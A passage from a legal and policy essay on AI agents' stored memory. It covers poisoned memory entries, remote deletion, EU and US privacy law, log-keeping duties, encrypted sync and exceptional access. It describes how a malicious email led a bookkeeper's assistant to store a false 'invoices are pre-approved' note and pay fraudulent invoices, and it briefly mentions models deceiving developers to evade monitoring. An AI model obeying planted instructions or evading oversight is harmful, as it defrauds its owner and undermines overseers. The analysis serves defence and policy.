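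Munirathinam proposes a common format with a field for each entry's source, and reports that this field helped most in recovering a poisoned store. A clean-up tool could use the field to find entry 212 from the malicious email. It wouldn't find entry 260 this way if the software listed the assistant as that entry's source, so the tool also needs the links between entries.

The provider of a hosted model receives the false note with the request, so it could look for the known sentence, decline to process the payment and explain why. That would also warn an owner who never reads security notices.

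An owner who is misusing the agent can skip the update or restore the removed notes from a backup. Refusing service or revoking access still works against such an owner, but it only stops the agent from acting through those services and does not remove the notes.

### A remote power to delete

An agent maker could avoid relying on owners by building in the power to delete memories remotely. There are precedents for both good and bad uses of such a power.

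In March 2011, Google removed more than 50 malicious apps from its Android app store and remotely deleted them from the phones of people who had installed them. Deleting the apps was not enough, because they had exploited security flaws to take control of phones, so Google also sent the affected phones a tool that undid the exploits, and emailed the owners. Presumably few owners wanted to keep the malware, and many would never have found it themselves. Within days, attackers were circulating a fake version of the clean-up tool, which is a good reason to require signatures on such tools.

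In July 2009, Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles after learning that the company selling them did not have the rights. The customers had done nothing wrong and wanted to keep the books, and one student had taken notes that referred to the deleted text. Amazon refunded the customers, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, apologised. To settle a lawsuit, the company promised not to delete books from Kindles in the United States except in certain cases, such as to remove harmful code.

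Deleting poisoned memory would have the same purpose as the Android removals, which was to protect the owner from an attacker. But Google removed known apps that were identical on every phone, while the same memory entry can be planted by an attacker in one owner's memory and genuine in another's. The sentence "this supplier's invoices are pre-approved" is false at the bookkeeper's firm but may be true at another, where the owner dictated it. A developer that deleted every match would destroy some genuine instructions, and it couldn't tell which without reading more of each owner's memory.

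The power could also be misused. Someone who stole the agent maker's signing key could erase memories on every device, or plant new ones if the mechanism allowed edits. A government could order the company to use the power. Owners who chose local-first software so that no company could interfere with their data would have good reason to object.

A power to set entries aside would provide most of the benefit with much less risk. The update would stop the agent from using a matching entry, show the entry to the owner with any record of where it came from, and let the owner delete or restore it. The bookkeeper's assistant would stop paying the false invoices even if nobody read the notice for a week, and a firm whose legitimate rule was set aside could restore it with one click. An owner committing fraud could restore an entry just as easily, so this power would help when an agent has been compromised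 but not when its owner is misusing it.

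## Privacy law and duties to keep records

European law restricts who may read information on somebody else's laptop, so a developer needs a legal basis for an update that searches the bookkeeper's notes for a planted sentence. Other rules require some developers to keep logs and report serious incidents, which encourages them to collect more information. Legislators wrote most of these rules before agents had lasting memories, so lawyers have to apply them by analogy, and courts have not yet answered several of the hardest questions.

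### Who is responsible when nothing leaves the laptop

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For agent memory stored on a laptop, the controller is normally the agent's owner.

The GDPR exempts private people when they process data for a "purely personal or household activity". The Court of Justice of the EU reads this exemption narrowly. In 2003 it refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the street. The exemption clearly covers an assistant that privately stores a friend's birthday and a mother's illness, but not one that keeps a freelancer's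 client list.

The bookkeeper's firm can't use the exemption either. Its assistant may remember the names and phone numbers of people at its suppliers, along with opinions about them, and those people have rights over that information. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, note that saved memory usually sits in storage that software can search. The law may so treat it like an ordinary database, with duties to give people access, correct errors, delete data and keep it secure. They add that California's privacy law covers inferences used to profile a consumer, so a conclusion the agent drew can carry the same duties as something the user typed. In Europe, if the paper supplier is a sole trader, the planted note about pre-approved invoices is probably inaccurate personal data, which the firm must correct.

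By contrast, an agent maker that ships its software and receives no data back will usually have no GDPR duties for the memory, because selling software does not by itself make a company the controller of what customers do with it. Recital 78 of the GDPR says only that makers of such products "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account, and recitals explain a law's aims without creating duties.

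However, a company can be a controller without seeing any data. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that a community of Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland shared responsibility for notes its members took while preaching door to door, whether or not the community had access to them, because it had organised and encouraged the preaching. One could argue that an agent maker similarly helps decide why and how the agent processes data when it chooses what the agent remembers by default. The argument seems weak for a general-purpose assistant, since owners use it for their own purposes. It would be stronger if the maker designed the memory to serve the maker's ends, such as steering owners towards its other products.

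### Once the device starts reporting

Suppose the agent maker adds a check that sends the maker a message whenever the software finds a known planted note. The maker decides why and how to process those messages, so it becomes the controller of those messages even though the memory stays on the laptop. It must tell people about the check, have a legal ground for it, and answer requests for access and erasure.

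Two GDPR principles limit the size of the archive the maker can build. Data minimisation allows a company to collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. The maker needs little more than a yes or no from each laptop to count those affected. It may need the malicious email to work out how the attack got in, but rarely the rest of the memory. Storage limitation requires the company to delete the data once it is no longer needed for that purpose. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, and the right number depends on the attack. In the bookkeeper's case, 98 days passed between the email of 3 March and the payment of 9 June. A company could more easily justify keeping suspicious messages that long than keeping everybody's requests.

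Developers that monitor for abuse can rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal ground under the GDPR. They must have a lawful aim and need the data to achieve it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that aim. The regulation's recitals give fraud prevention and network security as examples, and a search for planted notes fits these well.

In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that a private company can't, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in gathering information for the police, because policing is unrelated to its business. An agent maker may therefore protect its customers by looking for notes planted in its agent's memory, but it would need some other legal ground to keep customers' notes in case the police ask for them.

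The same ruling makes copying a whole memory file risky. Data about health, religion, politics or sex life needs explicit consent or another narrow justification, and legitimate interest isn't enough. The Court held that when a company collects sensitive and non-sensitive data together as one set, a single sensitive item can bring the whole set under this stricter rule, so one line about a diagnosis in MEMORY.md could make the rule apply to the entire file.

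A person who wants monitoring data erased can object to the company's use of it, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. The company can also keep data that it needs to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend a claim, so a fraudster can't use a deletion request to destroy evidence. Frazier and Joseph (2025), in *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, doubt whether users can trust a company to delete their data from every backup and training set. With local memory, a person named in a note has to ask the agent's owner to erase it, and may not know who the owner is.

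### Consent to read a device

Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the device itself by requiring the user's consent before anyone stores information on it or gains access to information already there. The exceptions cover access needed solely to transmit a communication, and access strictly necessary for an online service the user has asked for. The rule applies well beyond cookies, though people know it mainly from cookie banners.

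The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, interprets the rule broadly. Its *Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) apply the rule to any information on the device, personal or not, whoever put it there. They also cover companies' devices and devices provided to the user by somebody else. According to Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023), the final version of October 2024 made only minimal changes to the draft. A summary in the National Law Review says a device with a network interface can count even while it is offline, so disconnecting the laptop doesn't take it outside the rule.

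For agents, the most important term is "gaining access". The EDPB says a company gains access when it distributes software that contacts a server by itself, because the company has instructed the device to send the information. This applies even if the software runs locally, and the rule may still apply if a different party receives the data.

The clean-up tool for planted notes could work in several ways, and the rule affects each differently:

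- If the tool sends matching notes to the agent maker, the maker gains access to them. It needs consent unless the owner has asked for a service that can't work without sending them.
- If the tool sends only a yes or no, the same rule probably applies, since the answer still comes from information on the device.
- If the tool searches the notes, shows the owner the result and sends nothing, nobody else has gained access. Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice* describes the draft as covering local processing where information leaves the device. But the tool may still write a mark beside a suspect note, and the EDPB treats instructing software to create information on the device as storage.

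A hosted model needs some of the notes to answer the owner's request, so sending them probably falls under the exception for a requested service. Whether the provider may then use them for abuse monitoring is mainly a GDPR question.

Requiring consent does little harm to checks for compromise, which most owners would welcome, but an owner who is committing fraud can simply refuse.

The rule may soon change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes an express exception to Article 5(3), and a new Article 88a in the GDPR would govern access to the devices of natural persons. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal would create overlapping tests, whereas the present rule applies at the moment of access, before anyone has sorted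 the data into personal and non-personal. Agent memory illustrates the problem because a single file can contain a person's diagnosis, a company's payment rule and a software setting.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on its own position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position would not require consent for access needed to provide a service, measure an audience or ensure the security of the user's device. The security exception would fit a search for planted notes, but applying it to an owner who is defrauding others would be a stretch, since the owner's device is in no danger.

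The Council also wants a new GDPR article on AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the article would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate an AI system. "Operate" could plausibly include monitoring for abuse. None of this is law yet. KIberblick reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the institutions must agree on a text. Until they do, the existing consent rule applies.

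### European duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, includes duties to keep records. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone should get a loan. A bookkeeping assistant is probably not high-risk, but it would become high-risk if its maker sold it for choosing whom to hire. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but another part of the Digital Omnibus has postponed them, and KIberblick confirms that the delay has been in force since July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

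Article 12 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26(6) places the same duty, with the same limit, on the deployer, the organisation or professional who uses the system. Six months would have been long enough to connect the March email with the June payment.

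The Act does not define "control", and no court has had reason to interpret the word, because the duty hasn't taken effect. For a high-risk agent, the most likely outcome depends on who runs the machine.

| Where the agent runs | Who probably controls the logs | Who must keep them |
|---|---|---|
| The maker's servers | The maker, and perhaps the customer through an export function | Each, for the logs it controls |
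| A laptop administered by an employer | The employer | The employer |
| A self-employed person's own computer | That person | That person |
| A home computer, for private use | The owner | Nobody |

The more natural reading of "under their control" is that a maker has to build the logging function and explain it to customers, but needn't collect the logs. A regulator might argue instead that a maker controls any log it could fetch with a software update. But most modern software can update itself, so the phrase would then exclude few logs. That reading would also push makers to read data from customers' devices, which Article 5(3) restricts.

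Deleting a note from an agent's memory does not delete the log entry about it, so the log may still hold personal data that someone has asked the deployer to erase. Article 19 allows data protection law to change the six-month minimum for keeping logs. Logging a fingerprint of each note instead of its text would avoid much of the conflict, but an investigator would then need to get the note itself from somewhere else.

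Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale. The data can come from deployers or other sources, such as complaints and tests, so the maker doesn't need a live feed from every laptop. Article 73 requires the maker to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health or property. The ordinary deadline is 15 days after the maker becomes aware of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

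A maker that receives nothing from its customers may become aware of a serious incident very late. Article 26 partly makes up for this by requiring a deployer that finds a serious incident to tell the maker immediately. Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. That duty still applies when memory is stored locally, but the company can have less to report.

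### When American police want the notes

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches, and police usually need a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, people can lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine in two cases from the 1970s, one about bank records and one about dialled phone numbers. By that reasoning, notes on a laptop would be much better protected from police searches than the same notes on a company's server.

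The US Supreme Court has since narrowed the difference. In *Riley v. California* (2014), it required police to get a warrant before searching an arrested person's phone, because of how much personal information a phone holds. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the third-party doctrine to seven days of location records held by a phone company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it did the same for Google's Location History, which logged a phone's position about every two minutes.

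Police investigating the robbery of a Virginia credit union used a "geofence" warrant, which demands data on all phones near a place at a certain time. Google gave them anonymous records for 19 users, then fuller records for nine of them, and finally the names of three. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery. The US Supreme Court held that obtaining even two hours of location data was a search, but left a lower court to decide whether this unusual warrant made the search reasonable.

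The Court compared Location History to a personal journal that the user consults and can edit. It put the records in the same class as emails, documents and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are stored on Google's servers. An agent's memory seems at least as similar to a journal as Location History is. Users are often unaware of what an assistant has saved, which could weaken the comparison. But *Carpenter* protected phone records that users never looked at, and an agent's notes can reveal far more than a location.

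WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) presents wider protection for cloud data as a prediction, and warns that the third-party doctrine survives and that a statute already requires warrants for stored content. The legal difference between a laptop and a server may therefore become small. A practical difference remains, because one company can search every customer's records in response to a single warrant, while police looking for notes stored on laptops must first decide whose laptop to search.

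By its own count, Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved Location History onto users' devices, and it told the US Supreme Court that it could no longer answer such warrants for that data. The change protects innocent people who happen to be near a crime. It also means police can no longer use geofence warrants for this data to find a suspect, as they did in Chatrie's case after interviews and camera footage failed to identify one.

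### Reporting without searching

Under a US federal statute, Section 2258A, online communication and storage services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children once they know about it, and then preserve the report's contents for a year. The statute does not require them to monitor users or search for such material. A company that stores agent memory for its users may well be covered, but one that only sells software for the user's own computer probably isn't, and it would seldom learn of anything to report.

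The Fourth Amendment is a reason not to require companies to scan users' files. It restricts the government, so a company that chooses to scan its own service generally doesn't violate it. If the government compels the scan, the company may become the government's agent. Scanning everyone's files would then look like a mass search without warrants, and courts might exclude the resulting evidence.

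*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how a search that looks private can count as a government search. AOL's filter recognised one of four images attached to an email, and AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and viewed all four. A federal appeals court held that NCMEC was a governmental body or at least a government agent, and that opening the email was a search. AOL had chosen to scan, so the court didn't decide how the law would treat scanning required by Congress. But the ruling suggests that a law ordering agent makers to scan memory could make prosecutions harder.

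California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also requires reports without requiring a company to read users' notes. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with a very large amount of computing. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

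The definition covers far worse events than a stolen invoice payment. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. It also includes injuries caused by a model after its developer has lost control of it, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A developer needs some way to discover such events, but SB 53 doesn't require it to store users' conversations. A hijacked assistant on a laptop could contribute to one of these incidents without the model's developer finding out. The law also gives the public a way to report incidents, which helps if a victim recognises that AI was involved.

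### What a lawsuit did to deleted chats

Data on a company's servers can outlast the company's own deletion policy. In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because the newspaper wanted to look for copies of its articles. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. The order excluded OpenAI's Enterprise and Edu customers and businesses whose contracts provided for zero data retention, but it covered ordinary users, including people who had deleted a chat because it was private.

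OpenAI no longer had to save new data after late September 2025, but the data it had already saved under the order stayed available for the case. Wang later ordered the company to give the newspaper's side 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

The users had done nothing wrong and weren't parties to the lawsuit. The Fourth Amendment didn't help them because a newspaper, not the police, had asked for the data. A court order can override a promise to delete data after 30 days, and the case illustrates Frazier and Joseph's warning that the longer memories are kept, the more likely someone is to misuse, subpoena or breach them.

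Local memory would have kept the notes out of that order, though the order would still have applied to a hosted model's output. Local memory wouldn't protect an owner who is a party to a lawsuit. American courts can demand documents in a party's "possession, custody, or control", and a party that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence. If the paper supplier sued an American bookkeeper's firm, the firm could not erase MEMORY.md. It would also have to stop the assistant from condensing its notes and removing outdated entries, since this routine cleanup could destroy evidence.

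### Which way the law leans

Supporters of local memory can point out that European law requires controllers to design for data protection, and that keeping an agent's notes on the owner's device is one of the most thorough ways to minimise collection. Nothing in the AI Act, SB 53 or Section 2258A requires a company to store everyone's agent memory centrally. The EU's Digital Services Act also forbids imposing a general monitoring duty on the online intermediaries it covers. Google moved hundreds of millions of location histories out of its own reach while police were still using them, which suggests that American law allows companies to give up access to user data.

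This argument is weakest on security. The GDPR also requires controllers to protect personal data against unauthorised changes, and with local memory the controller is usually the owner. A small firm is then legally responsible for detecting an attack that its software's maker understands much better. Leaving less data with large companies improves privacy, but it doesn't ensure that anyone is protecting the agent's notes.

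There is a good legal case for narrow monitoring. European law recognises fraud prevention and security as reasons to process data, and under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems are expected to investigate how their products perform. In the United States, a company may generally check what passes through its own service if it has told users that it does so. In both places, a provider of hosted models could probably defend scanning requests for a known planted note, keeping the flagged ones for a few months and deleting the rest.

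The legal case for monitoring is weaker when it involves searching the owner's device for evidence of crimes. EU governments can pass laws that limit the ePrivacy rules to fight crime, so a legislature could require monitoring that a company couldn't justify on its own. But such a law must be necessary and proportionate, and the Court of Justice has repeatedly rejected laws requiring phone and internet companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight ordinary crime. A law requiring everyone's agent memory to be copied would be even more intrusive. For now, a developer has fairly good legal grounds to examine the data it receives, but poor grounds to demand data that stays on the owner's device.

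### A hobbyist's agent

When somebody in the EU runs OpenClaw at home with a hosted model, the household exemption covers their private notes, and the AI Act doesn't treat private users as deployers. The model provider is responsible for the requests it receives, including any notes inside them.

Even OpenClaw's daily update check may fall under Article 5(3), because the EDPB reads the rule as also covering technical details that aren't personal. The maker would then need consent or a good argument that the check is strictly necessary for a service the owner asked for. That would be easier to argue for security updates than for usage statistics.

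If a hobbyist starts using the agent to invoice customers, the GDPR's household exemption no longer covers that work. The hobbyist becomes the controller of the customers' data and must respond if a customer asks what the agent has stored about them. The exemption limits only the GDPR, so fraud laws still apply, and police can still seize the computer under the usual criminal procedures.

### An employee's laptop

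The bookkeeper's firm is the controller of the assistant's work notes, even though they are stored on a laptop the bookkeeper carries home, but the firm can't read them whenever it likes. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of privacy after an employer read a worker's messages, including personal ones, on a work account. The Romanian courts had failed to check whether the employer had told the worker in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether it could have used a less intrusive method.

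The bookkeeper's consent is unlikely to be enough under the GDPR, because employees often can't refuse freely. A firm would do better to announce the monitoring, limit it to work notes and rely on its legitimate interest in preventing fraud. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Digital Omnibus would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used the right to see their data to defend their rights at work, and a bookkeeper accused of approving the fraudulent invoice might want the assistant's records for the same reason.

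After the fraud, the firm may have a duty to investigate. Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes unlawful alteration of personal data as well as leaks, so a planted note about a person can count as one. The firm must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Without a log of what the assistant read and sent, the firm would struggle to judge that risk.

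If the firm also bought an agent to rank job applicants, it would become the deployer of a high-risk system. From December 2027 it would have to keep the agent's logs, which are stored on its laptops, for at least six months. It would struggle to argue that the logs were outside its control, because its own staff administer the laptops.

### A company that sells a local agent

Suppose a company sells an agent to accountants and recruiters across Europe, and the software sends no data back to the company. The company has few GDPR duties for the memory the agent stores on its customers' laptops. The recruiters' version is still a high-risk product, so the company must build in automatic logging and explain to customers how to collect and read the logs. The recruiters, who control the laptops, must keep the logs.

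Article 72 still requires the company to actively look for problems, so it might run its own attacks against the agent, survey recruiters and let them send selected log entries after an incident. With the owner's informed consent, the software could automatically report finding a planted note. If the company turned on these reports by default, it would need to show that they were strictly necessary for something the customer had asked for, and it would become the controller of any personal data it received.

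The EU's Cyber Resilience Act adds a duty that applies whether or not a company holds anybody's notes. From September 2026, companies that sell software must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours of learning of them. A flaw that lets a stranger's email write to memory might well count. In the bookkeeper's case, one customer's complaint in June could start the 24-hour period if it reached the company and somebody there recognised an attack.

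## End-to-end encryption and requests for access

Many owners will want their agent's notes on both a phone and a laptop. Encrypted sync lets a company transfer the notes between them without being able to read them. Messaging services have worked this way for years, so governments and security engineers have already argued at length over what such a company should do when someone uses its service to commit a crime.

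### What the sync server can see

End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and the intended recipient can read a message, even though a company's server passes it on. According to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024), nobody else may learn anything about the content, not even its first letter or whether it contains a given word. The formal definition makes an exception only for the message's length.

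With synced memory, the sender and the recipient are two devices that belong to the same person. Designs vary, but a typical one works like this:

1. The laptop creates a random memory key and never sends it to the server in readable form.
2. When the owner adds a phone, the phone creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock something that only the phone's private key can open. Once the owner approves the phone, the laptop locks the memory key with the phone's public key and sends it through the server.
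3. When the agent saves a note, the laptop encrypts it with the memory key and uploads the result.
4. The phone downloads the encrypted note, decrypts it and adds it to its own copy of the memory.

An owner who loses every device also loses the memory key. Because of a similar risk, Apple makes people set up a recovery contact or recovery key before they turn on Advanced Data Protection, its optional end-to-end encryption for iCloud.

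The server still records which account uploaded something, from which device and network address, when, and how large it was. In the bookkeeper's case, it would record that the laptop uploaded a few dozen bytes on 3 March, when the assistant saved the false note about the paper supplier. The records for thousands of harmless notes would look the same. Software can also hide the length by padding every note to a standard size.

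The strict promise also rules out letting the server check whether a note contains a known planted sentence. A safety team might think this check harmless, but even a yes-or-no answer would reveal something about the note's content.

### The argument over access for the authorities

Governments have asked for "exceptional access", meaning a way for police or intelligence agencies to read a particular user's data with legal authorisation and the company's help. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015), a report by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, advises legislators to reject exceptional access unless somebody produces a concrete design that answers the report's objections. Levy and Robinson (2018), who were both technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argue in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* that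 workable designs may exist.

Abelson and colleagues largely agree with Levy and Robinson that the authorities sometimes have a legitimate need for access. Abelson and colleagues don't object to lawful surveillance orders, but they doubt that encryption leaves the police without effective surveillance. In 1992, an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible, but by 2015 the police had much better surveillance than they did in 1992. Levy and Robinson accept that investigators can't expect to get everything.

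The main dispute is whether a company can open one person's data without weakening everyone's security. In the older proposal, key escrow, the app encrypts each message with a fresh key and then locks that key twice, once for the recipient and once for an escrow agent who serves the authorities. Anyone who steals the agent's key can read every message ever locked with it. This defeats forward secrecy, the practice of discarding each key after use so that a later theft doesn't expose old messages. Abelson and colleagues add that such a system would be very complex, which makes security flaws more likely, and that its keys would attract the most capable attackers.

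For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown intruders used a lawful-access feature in a Vodafone telephone switch to wiretap 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister.

Levy and Robinson also reject global key escrow, calling it a "catastrophically dumb solution". They suggest that the company silently add an investigator to a group chat or call. The company usually runs the directory that each app uses to identify the people and devices in a conversation, so it can add one more. The messages stay encrypted but go to an extra recipient, and the target's app doesn't show the usual notice. A person at the company would have to carry out each request.

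This avoids a master key, and the investigator receives only what people send after the investigator joins. But the apps need a way to hide a participant, and a corrupt employee or an intruder could use it too. Levy and Robinson reply that a company can already harm its users in many ways, and that exceptional access shouldn't make this more likely or easier to exploit. That seems hard to achieve here, because an app that hid a participant would be working as designed, whereas at present a researcher who caught it doing so would have found a fault that the company must explain.

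They also disagree about which governments should have access. Abelson and colleagues ask whether a British developer whose app has users in China would have to open it to the Chinese police. Levy and Robinson want governments, rather than companies, to set minimum standards of oversight that a country must meet before companies accept its requests. Such standards could guide a company that is free to refuse requests, but might not help one that depends for staff or sales on a country that doesn't meet them.

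### What access to synced memory would involve

Levy and Robinson wrote about adding a hidden participant to a conversation. With synced memory, the company would instead add a hidden device to the owner's account in step 2. The laptop would have to accept the device without asking the owner, then send it the memory key.

Adding a hidden device would be much more intrusive than listening to a chat. A new participant in a chat normally sees only later messages, but a new device downloads the whole memory, because an assistant is of little use without its old notes. Levy and Robinson compare their proposal to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines, but a hidden device would also copy private records that already exist.

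Among the technical objections, the loss of forward secrecy matters less for agent memory, because the owner's devices have to keep the memory key for as long as the owner needs the notes. But a thief who stole that one key could read months of notes about many parts of a person's life, so the danger of creating a target for thieves matters more.

Exceptional access would not replace central monitoring. Levy and Robinson say their principles don't address how governments discover which accounts criminals use. An investigator could read the agent memory of an owner already under suspicion, but would not notice the same planted note appearing on thousands of laptops. Exceptional access helps only after something else has identified a suspect, and mainly against misuse, since victims of a compromise would cooperate anyway.

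If the memory never leaves the laptop, the police have no sync company to ask for it. They would have to seize the laptop or break into it, and Levy and Robinson think getting data from a seized, encrypted device may be harder to do proportionately.

### The British notice to Apple

In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that Britain's Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice about Advanced Data Protection. Keenan and Basri (2026) explain in *The Ticker Tape* that such a notice obliges a company to maintain the ability to help when a warrant arrives, which can include removing encryption it applied itself. The notice doesn't authorise surveillance, and the company may not reveal it without permission. According to press reports, Apple's notice covered users worldwide.

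Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from British users that month and challenged the notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears certain national security cases. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a new order in September. *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new order as limited to users in the UK. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

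The government refused to confirm that any notice existed until the tribunal confirmed it on 19 November 2026. The three judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected the argument that confirmation would damage national security. They have not decided whether the notice is lawful, and its contents remain secret. The parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027.

After the ruling, a government spokesperson said that Apple had helped investigators for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). But Apple can't decrypt data protected by keys that only its users hold, so this requirement seems to prevent it from offering such protection in Britain. The notice's secrecy is also hard to reconcile with Levy and Robinson's principle that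 transparency is essential.

*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that, as of 21 November, new users in Britain still couldn't turn on Advanced Data Protection. Existing users would have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline.

The effect on agent memory depends on where the owner keeps the files. Somebody in London who syncs an OpenClaw memory folder through iCloud Drive gives Apple a copy that it can decrypt, unless the account still has Advanced Data Protection from before the withdrawal. Somebody in Paris can turn the protection on. The London owner can also encrypt the folder with separate software before uploading it. Apple did not apply that encryption and has no key to it. Levy and Robinson did not expect criminals to switch services just because they learned of an access scheme. Perhaps few people would leave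 a messaging app that all their contacts use, but an agent's owner can stop syncing a folder without asking anybody. The notice therefore mostly affects people who rely on Apple's settings, and has less effect on owners who take care to hide misuse.

### Abuse controls that work without reading everything

A messaging company that can't read messages can still act against abuse by using metadata, for instance when a new account contacts hundreds of strangers in an hour. It can also act on user reports, because encryption doesn't hide a message from its recipient. When a WhatsApp user reports someone, the app sends the company up to five of that person's most recent messages.

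A malicious user could invent a message and report it. Message franking, which Facebook introduced for encrypted chats in 2016, prevents this by letting the recipient prove what the sender sent:

1. The sender's app picks a random one-time key and uses it to compute a check code from the message. It encrypts the message and the one-time key together, and attaches the check code outside the encryption.
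2. The server can't recover the message from the check code, because it doesn't have the one-time key. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a stamp covering the check code, the two accounts and the time. It then delivers everything to the recipient.
3. The recipient's app decrypts the message and the one-time key, recomputes the check code, and rejects the message if the codes differ.
4. If the recipient reports the message, the app sends the company the message, the one-time key, the check code and the stamp. The company recomputes the check code and the stamp. If both match, the message came from that account at that time.

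The company reads only the messages that people report. Only the company can verify the stamp, so a leaked report doesn't prove to anyone else who wrote the message. But in 2018, the cryptographers Dodis, Grubbs, Ristenpart and Woodage showed that Facebook's version could fail for attachments, because an attacker could send an abusive picture that the recipient saw but the report left out.

Franking could have helped the bookkeeper if the March message had come through an encrypted messenger instead of by email. The bookkeeper could have reported it with proof, and the messaging company could have banned the sender and looked for similar reports. This would have worked no matter where the assistant kept its memory. But the assistant read the message in March, and the bookkeeper may never have looked at it. By June, the message and its one-time key might be gone.

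### Where the comparison with messaging breaks down

In a conversation between two people, either can report the other, but an agent's memory is usually read only by its owner. If the owner uses it to plan a fraud, nobody else could report the notes. Victims can report what the agent did to them, but not what it stored.

The other controls lose much of their value too. Metadata from a sync service shows one account writing to itself, so it lacks the record of who contacts whom that a messaging service's metadata provides. Franking would prove only that the owner's device uploaded a certain note on a certain day. That could help the bookkeeper persuade a bank that the false note dates from March, but it would not show who caused the assistant to write it.

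A messaging server can also relay messages without decrypting them, whereas a hosted model has to process the notes in its prompt as readable text. Knodel and colleagues conclude that ordinary processing on a company's server is incompatible with end-to-end encryption. Fully homomorphic encryption makes it possible to compute on data without decrypting it, but they cite an estimate that this would cost about $5,000 per word for an average-sized language model. Sealed hardware is far cheaper, but its security depends on the hardware and its makers as well as on cryptography.

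In *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, Constantin (2026) reports that Moxie Marlinspike, a co-founder of the encrypted messaging app Signal, objects to companies using their position to watch their users. The article also describes Confer, a chatbot Marlinspike runs, whose conversations only the user can read.

But the comparison with messaging is also unfair to the model provider. A messaging company delivers a criminal's words, while a hosted model may write a fraudulent invoice or break into a server. The provider therefore has a much stronger reason to check its model's work than a messaging company has to read its users' messages.

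Knodel and colleagues do not count the company that hosts an assistant as a third party to a question someone asks the assistant directly, but they do count it as a third party to a friend's encrypted message that the assistant adds to the request. One memory file can hold both kinds of material, and its owner can consent to sharing only their own.

### The correspondent who never agreed

Suppose a friend, Ana, tells the bookkeeper over Signal that she is having chemotherapy, and sets the message to disappear after a week. The assistant reads the chat to arrange a lunch and saves a note that Ana is ill until May. A week later the message is gone from both phones, but the note remains. If the assistant uses a hosted model, the provider may receive the note whenever the assistant loads its memory file.

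The assistant read the message after the bookkeeper's phone had decrypted it, so nobody broke the encryption. Ana's privacy settings could not have prevented this. Nabil Benamar points out in *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* (CircleID, 2026) that a sender cannot know whether a recipient's agent is also reading the messages.

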